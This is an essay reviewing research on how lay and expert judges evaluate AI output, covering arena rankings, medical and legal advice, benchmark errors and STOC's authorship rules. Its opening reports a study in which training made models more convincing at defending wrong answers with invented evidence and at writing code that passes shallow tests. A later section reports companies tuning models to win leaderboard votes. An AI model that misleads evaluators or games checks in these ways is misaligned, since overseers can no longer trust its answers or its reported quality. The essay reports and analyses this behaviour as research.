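Training the models raised people's approval of the answers by between 6 and 14 percentage points but hardly changed how many were correct. In the first row, people did worse than chance after the training. The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers, with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the few simple tests the students tried. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazier.

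These were small models by today's standards, and the judges had limited time. The correct answers to the reading questions came from similar people with no time limit, so extra time can partly substitute for expertise. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on actual correctness instead, it gave more right answers and misled people much less often.

Experts and other readers can also disagree about which of two texts is better. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked AI models and writers trained at leading American writing programmes to imitate famous authors in passages of up to 450 words. The judges were 28 writers with the same training and 516 general readers with college educations, and none of them knew who had written what. When the models worked from instructions and a few examples, the odds ratios in the study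 imply that the trained writers chose the AI's passage as the better written about 27 per cent of the time, and the general readers about 57 per cent of the time. The general readers hardly agreed with one another, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers.

The general readers weren't necessarily wrong, because people read fiction for different reasons. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) finds two main types of reader in such data and treats their differences as meaningful. One type is made up largely of lay readers who value accessible text and varied vocabulary. A publisher who wants to sell novels may care more about the 516 than the 28. But the general readers' preference doesn't show that the AI wrote as well as a trained novelist by novelists' own standards.

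Even close agreement among lay judges doesn't make them accurate. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) reanalyses ratings of text summaries by crowdworkers and experts. Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, so the crowd was responding to something real. But the crowd's overall ratings had almost no correlation with the experts' (0.068). Summary length explained almost nothing about the crowd's ratings.

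Medicine is a better test than fiction because medical advice can be plainly wrong. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians assessed GPT-3's answers to 150 questions from an online medical service and rated 44 per cent as low in accuracy. About a hundred lay people then rated a selection of answers without knowing the source. They called 95 per cent of the accurate AI answers valid, along with 87 per cent of the inaccurate ones and 81 per cent of the doctors' answers. In a separate test, people correctly guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written an answer only about half the time, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

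The study's standard of accuracy may be biased, because the physicians who set it seem to have known that they were marking an AI's answers, and Shekar and colleagues found that this made them harsher. Six other physicians, who didn't know who had written each answer, found no significant difference between the AI's answers and the doctors'. Even so, the lay people barely distinguished the answers the first physicians accepted from those they rejected.

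A smaller study, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), compared ten lay people with five physicians. Lay people tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate. With Gemini, lay people put more trust in the answers that physicians rated as more accurate. With so few judges, either pattern could be due to chance, but if the first is real, it would be a problem for any company that trained its model to please lay readers.

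*Objection Overruled!* (2024) reports that lay people who didn't know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on it when it came from a language model than when it came from a lawyer. The model's advice used more complex language, which may have made it seem more professional. Lawyers also don't usually answer a legal problem in one paragraph, so the format suited the model. The study tested how persuasive the advice was, which doesn't establish whether it was correct.

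The length of an explanation can have a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Smyth (2024) reports that users tended to overestimate the accuracy of AI answers, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The gap between users' confidence and the answers' accuracy narrowed when the explanations reflected the model's confidence in its answer.

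Companies often use one AI model to judge another, which is quicker but may only reproduce a lay reader's judgment. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), an AI judge agreed with lay users 80 per cent of the time on dietetics and mental health, and less often with specialists. It agreed with the specialists more when told to act as an expert. Newer models do better, but not reliably. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) found that AI judges generally chose the same best clinical system as specialists did, but ranked the others quite differently.

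### Style in public rankings

Non-experts also determine some of the best-known rankings of AI models. On sites called arenas, a user asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into ratings on the same scale as chess ratings, but a non-expert decides who wins each contest.

*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) estimated how much of a model's rating came from the style of its answers. It included the differences in length and formatting between the two answers being compared as variables in the rating calculation, and found that length had the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose considerably.

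The following April, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the same site. The Decoder reported that it dropped to fifth when the site corrected for style. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference.

A more recent study, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Answers with more bold text or a more varied vocabulary were more likely to win, even after the study controlled for which model wrote them and for other features of style. Correcting for all the measured features moved 36 of the models by at least ten places. In July, the site's own correction moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first on its live ranking.

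Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that correcting the ranking for style makes it a better measure of ability. For the 38 models that also appear in a broad index of benchmark results, the original ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the index, and the fully corrected one 0.64. Correcting for style can remove some of the quality too, because headings and bold text can make a long answer easier to use, and better models may write better-organised answers. An experiment that changed the layout and kept the content fixed would separate the effect of layout from that of content.

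Votes do contain some information about ability. In *RSI Arena* (2026), people's ratings of ten models correlated at 0.73 with the models' progress on benchmarks. But when two answers differed in length, the longer one won 72 per cent of the votes, and correcting for style reduced the range of the ratings from 365 points to 208. By the Elo formula, this cuts the top model's odds of beating the bottom one from about 8:1 to about 3:1.

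### Odd mistakes on easy tasks

Polished output makes people overestimate a machine, but strange mistakes can make them underestimate it. If a person can't count the letters in a short word, it is reasonable to doubt her mathematical ability. Suppose that one in 1,000 good mathematicians would fail such a test, compared with one in 50 other people. A failure would then divide the odds that she is a good mathematician by 20. A language model reads words in chunks that often contain several letters, so counting letters can be hard for it for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. If models that are strong and weak in mathematics fail the test equally often, a failure is no evidence about a model's mathematical ability.

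*Human Learning about AI* (2024) calls this mistake the projection of human difficulty onto AI, and finds it in laboratory experiments. It also describes a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Users lost much more trust in the AI after an unhelpful answer they didn't expect than after an equally unhelpful one that was closer to what they expected, and they used the AI less afterwards.

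A later experiment casts some doubt on how far this affects what people do. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten diagrams drawn by an AI tool, with one, three or five errors, placed on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents with one error to 24 with three and 21 with five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, these participants had seen ten examples of the same task, which is much better evidence than someone has when they judge a chatbot's chemistry from one failed riddle.

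People also make the opposite mistake of trusting a system on one task because it succeeded at another. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of how people generalise from a model's right and wrong answers, across 79 tasks. People's predictions followed consistent patterns, but these didn't match the models' abilities. Where mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, because its successes had encouraged them to rely on it for questions it got wrong.

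Because an AI system's abilities are uneven, two people can use the same system for a week and place it at opposite ends of the range from a cat to a clever human. One has read its essay on the French Revolution, while the other has watched it lose track of a simple board game. Both observations are accurate, but each covers only some of the system's abilities.

### Progress that users can't see

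As models improve, their obvious mistakes tend to disappear first, because users complain about them. Suppose a company releases three models in turn. Some of their answers contain an error that an ordinary user would notice, some contain an error that only a specialist would notice, and the two kinds of error occur independently.

| Model | Answers with a visible error | Answers with a hidden error | Answers that look right to the user | Answers that are right |
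|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 30% | 80% | 56% |
| Second | 2% | 30% | 98% | 69% |
| Third | 1% | 5% | 99% | 94% |

The user sees the second model as a great advance and the third as hardly any better. A specialist would consider the third the larger improvement, because it cuts the share of wrong answers from 31 per cent to 6. If the user concludes that progress has stopped at about the level of a clever human, it is because he cannot check answers beyond that level.

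In the experiment on literary imitation, experts saw a larger improvement in AI than general readers did. Chakrabarty and colleagues also trained a model on the complete works of each of 30 authors and repeated the comparison. Trained writers now chose the AI's passage as the better written 58 per cent of the time, up from about 27 per cent, a rise of about 31 points. General readers chose it about 70 per cent of the time, up from about 57 per cent, a rise of about 13 points. The comparison is rough, because the first test covered 50 authors. But the experts saw AI go from well below trained writers to slightly above them, while the general readers had preferred the AI all along.

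Many users also never ask a question hard enough to tell the models apart. Someone who wants help with a polite email to a landlord would get a good one from last year's model, and a new model's ability to prove theorems wouldn't make it better. Similarly, a beginner who loses every chess game to a club player can't tell when that opponent becomes a grandmaster.

Non-experts can also think a model has improved when it has barely changed. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, people approved of more of a model's answers after it was trained, even though hardly any more were correct. Ordinary users' impressions are therefore weak evidence for or against a ceiling on machine ability.

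### Measures that don't need an equally skilled judge

People can measure ability beyond their own if something other than their judgement decides the result. Contests make this possible when the rules determine who wins, as in chess. They work less well when voters decide. A company can also exploit the luck in any rating by entering many versions and publishing the best. Willison quotes a study that identified 27 versions of a model that Meta tested privately in an arena before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each receive a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. Contests between machines also don't show how either machine compares with people, unless people compete too.

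In mathematics, a program such as Lean can check a proof that no person has understood, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis, if someone has vetted the formal statement. But it can't determine whether a theorem was worth proving. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, urges mathematicians to ask what they want to happen to their subject, as well as what will happen to it. Most work in other fields has no equivalent of a formal proof.

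Non-experts can judge predictions because anyone can see whether the event happened. But luck hides small differences in skill, so it takes over a thousand questions to detect a modest lead. A forecaster can also look skilled by copying market prices. Predictions about the distant future are the hardest to use because the model will be obsolete before anyone can score them.

When no correct answer is available, an evaluator can still look for contradictions in a system's answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tried this on chess, forecasting and legal decisions. They found a chess program that gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after they added a felony to his record. GPT-4 predicted that a sports record would get better and then worse, which a record can't do.

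The method can prove that a machine is wrong without showing which answer is right. If a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance that a party will win an election and a 50 per cent chance that it won't, the two add up to 120 per cent instead of 100. At least one of them must be off by 10 points or more, and a judge who knows nothing about politics can see that. However, a forecaster who says 50 per cent to both would pass the test without telling anyone anything useful. Failing the test doesn't show that a machine is worse than people, because people contradict themselves too, and the chess program with inconsistent evaluations may still beat every human player.

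Another approach is to hire professionals to do the same job and compare the results without saying which is which. The Remote Labor Index similarly compares AI's work with work that freelancers delivered. The comparison with people is direct, but someone still has to decide which result is better. A client may miss the same hidden errors as any other lay judge, while using another professional costs more and makes the test depend on that person's skill. The outcome also depends on who is hired to do the job, since a machine that beats the typical freelancer may still be worse than the best one.

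### When the experts are wrong

Experts usually judge AI systems better than lay people do, but they also make mistakes and disagree. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians grading answers to medical cases agreed with one another 67 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the task. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check them. The experts caught 44 per cent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the sound ratings.

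Experts also write the answer keys for benchmarks. In 2024 Gema and colleagues checked a sample of MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and estimated that about 6.5 per cent of its questions contained errors. In the virology section, 57 per cent of the questions they checked had errors. Harder tests can have more errors, because fewer people can check them. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse examined the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and found that published research directly contradicted about 29 per cent of the official answers.

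A chemist who knew every correct answer would score about 71 per cent on a test with that many errors. Models that kept improving would appear to level off at about the same score, and someone who trusted the answer key could easily mistake this for a limit at human level. A model could score higher only by matching the key's mistakes, perhaps because it had seen the answers in training.

If a strong model and an expert disagree, either could be wrong. When models were much weaker than experts, it was usually safe to assume the model was wrong. As models improve, more of these disagreements will be due to the expert's mistakes, and someone has to investigate each one to find out which was wrong.

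### Authors who don't understand their own papers

AI can now put researchers in the position of a non-expert judge, with results under their own names that they can't assess. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 partly for this reason. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. Authors of this kind probably couldn't answer basic questions after a talk.

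Each author can now appear on at most five submissions, and the organisers publish every submission with its authors' names. STOC's *Call for Papers* also requires all authors to be human. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, and STOC lists 1,665.

Authors must also explain their work in a video of 20 to 30 minutes. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help with the slides, but an author has to appear on screen and give the talk, which should reflect the authors' own understanding. The video can't correct an error in the paper or supply a missing proof.

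An author could rehearse a talk without understanding much of it, so questions may test understanding better. *greCAPTCHA* (2026) tested researchers on their own papers and on papers they had never seen. They scored about 98 out of 100 at spotting a planted error in either, so that task didn't identify the author. On questions about how the work might fail, they averaged 46 on their own papers and 16 on the others. The low score on their own papers suggests that a strict test of understanding would reject some honest researchers too.

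STOC's reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. They could therefore reject a correct proof of an important theorem because none of its authors can explain it.
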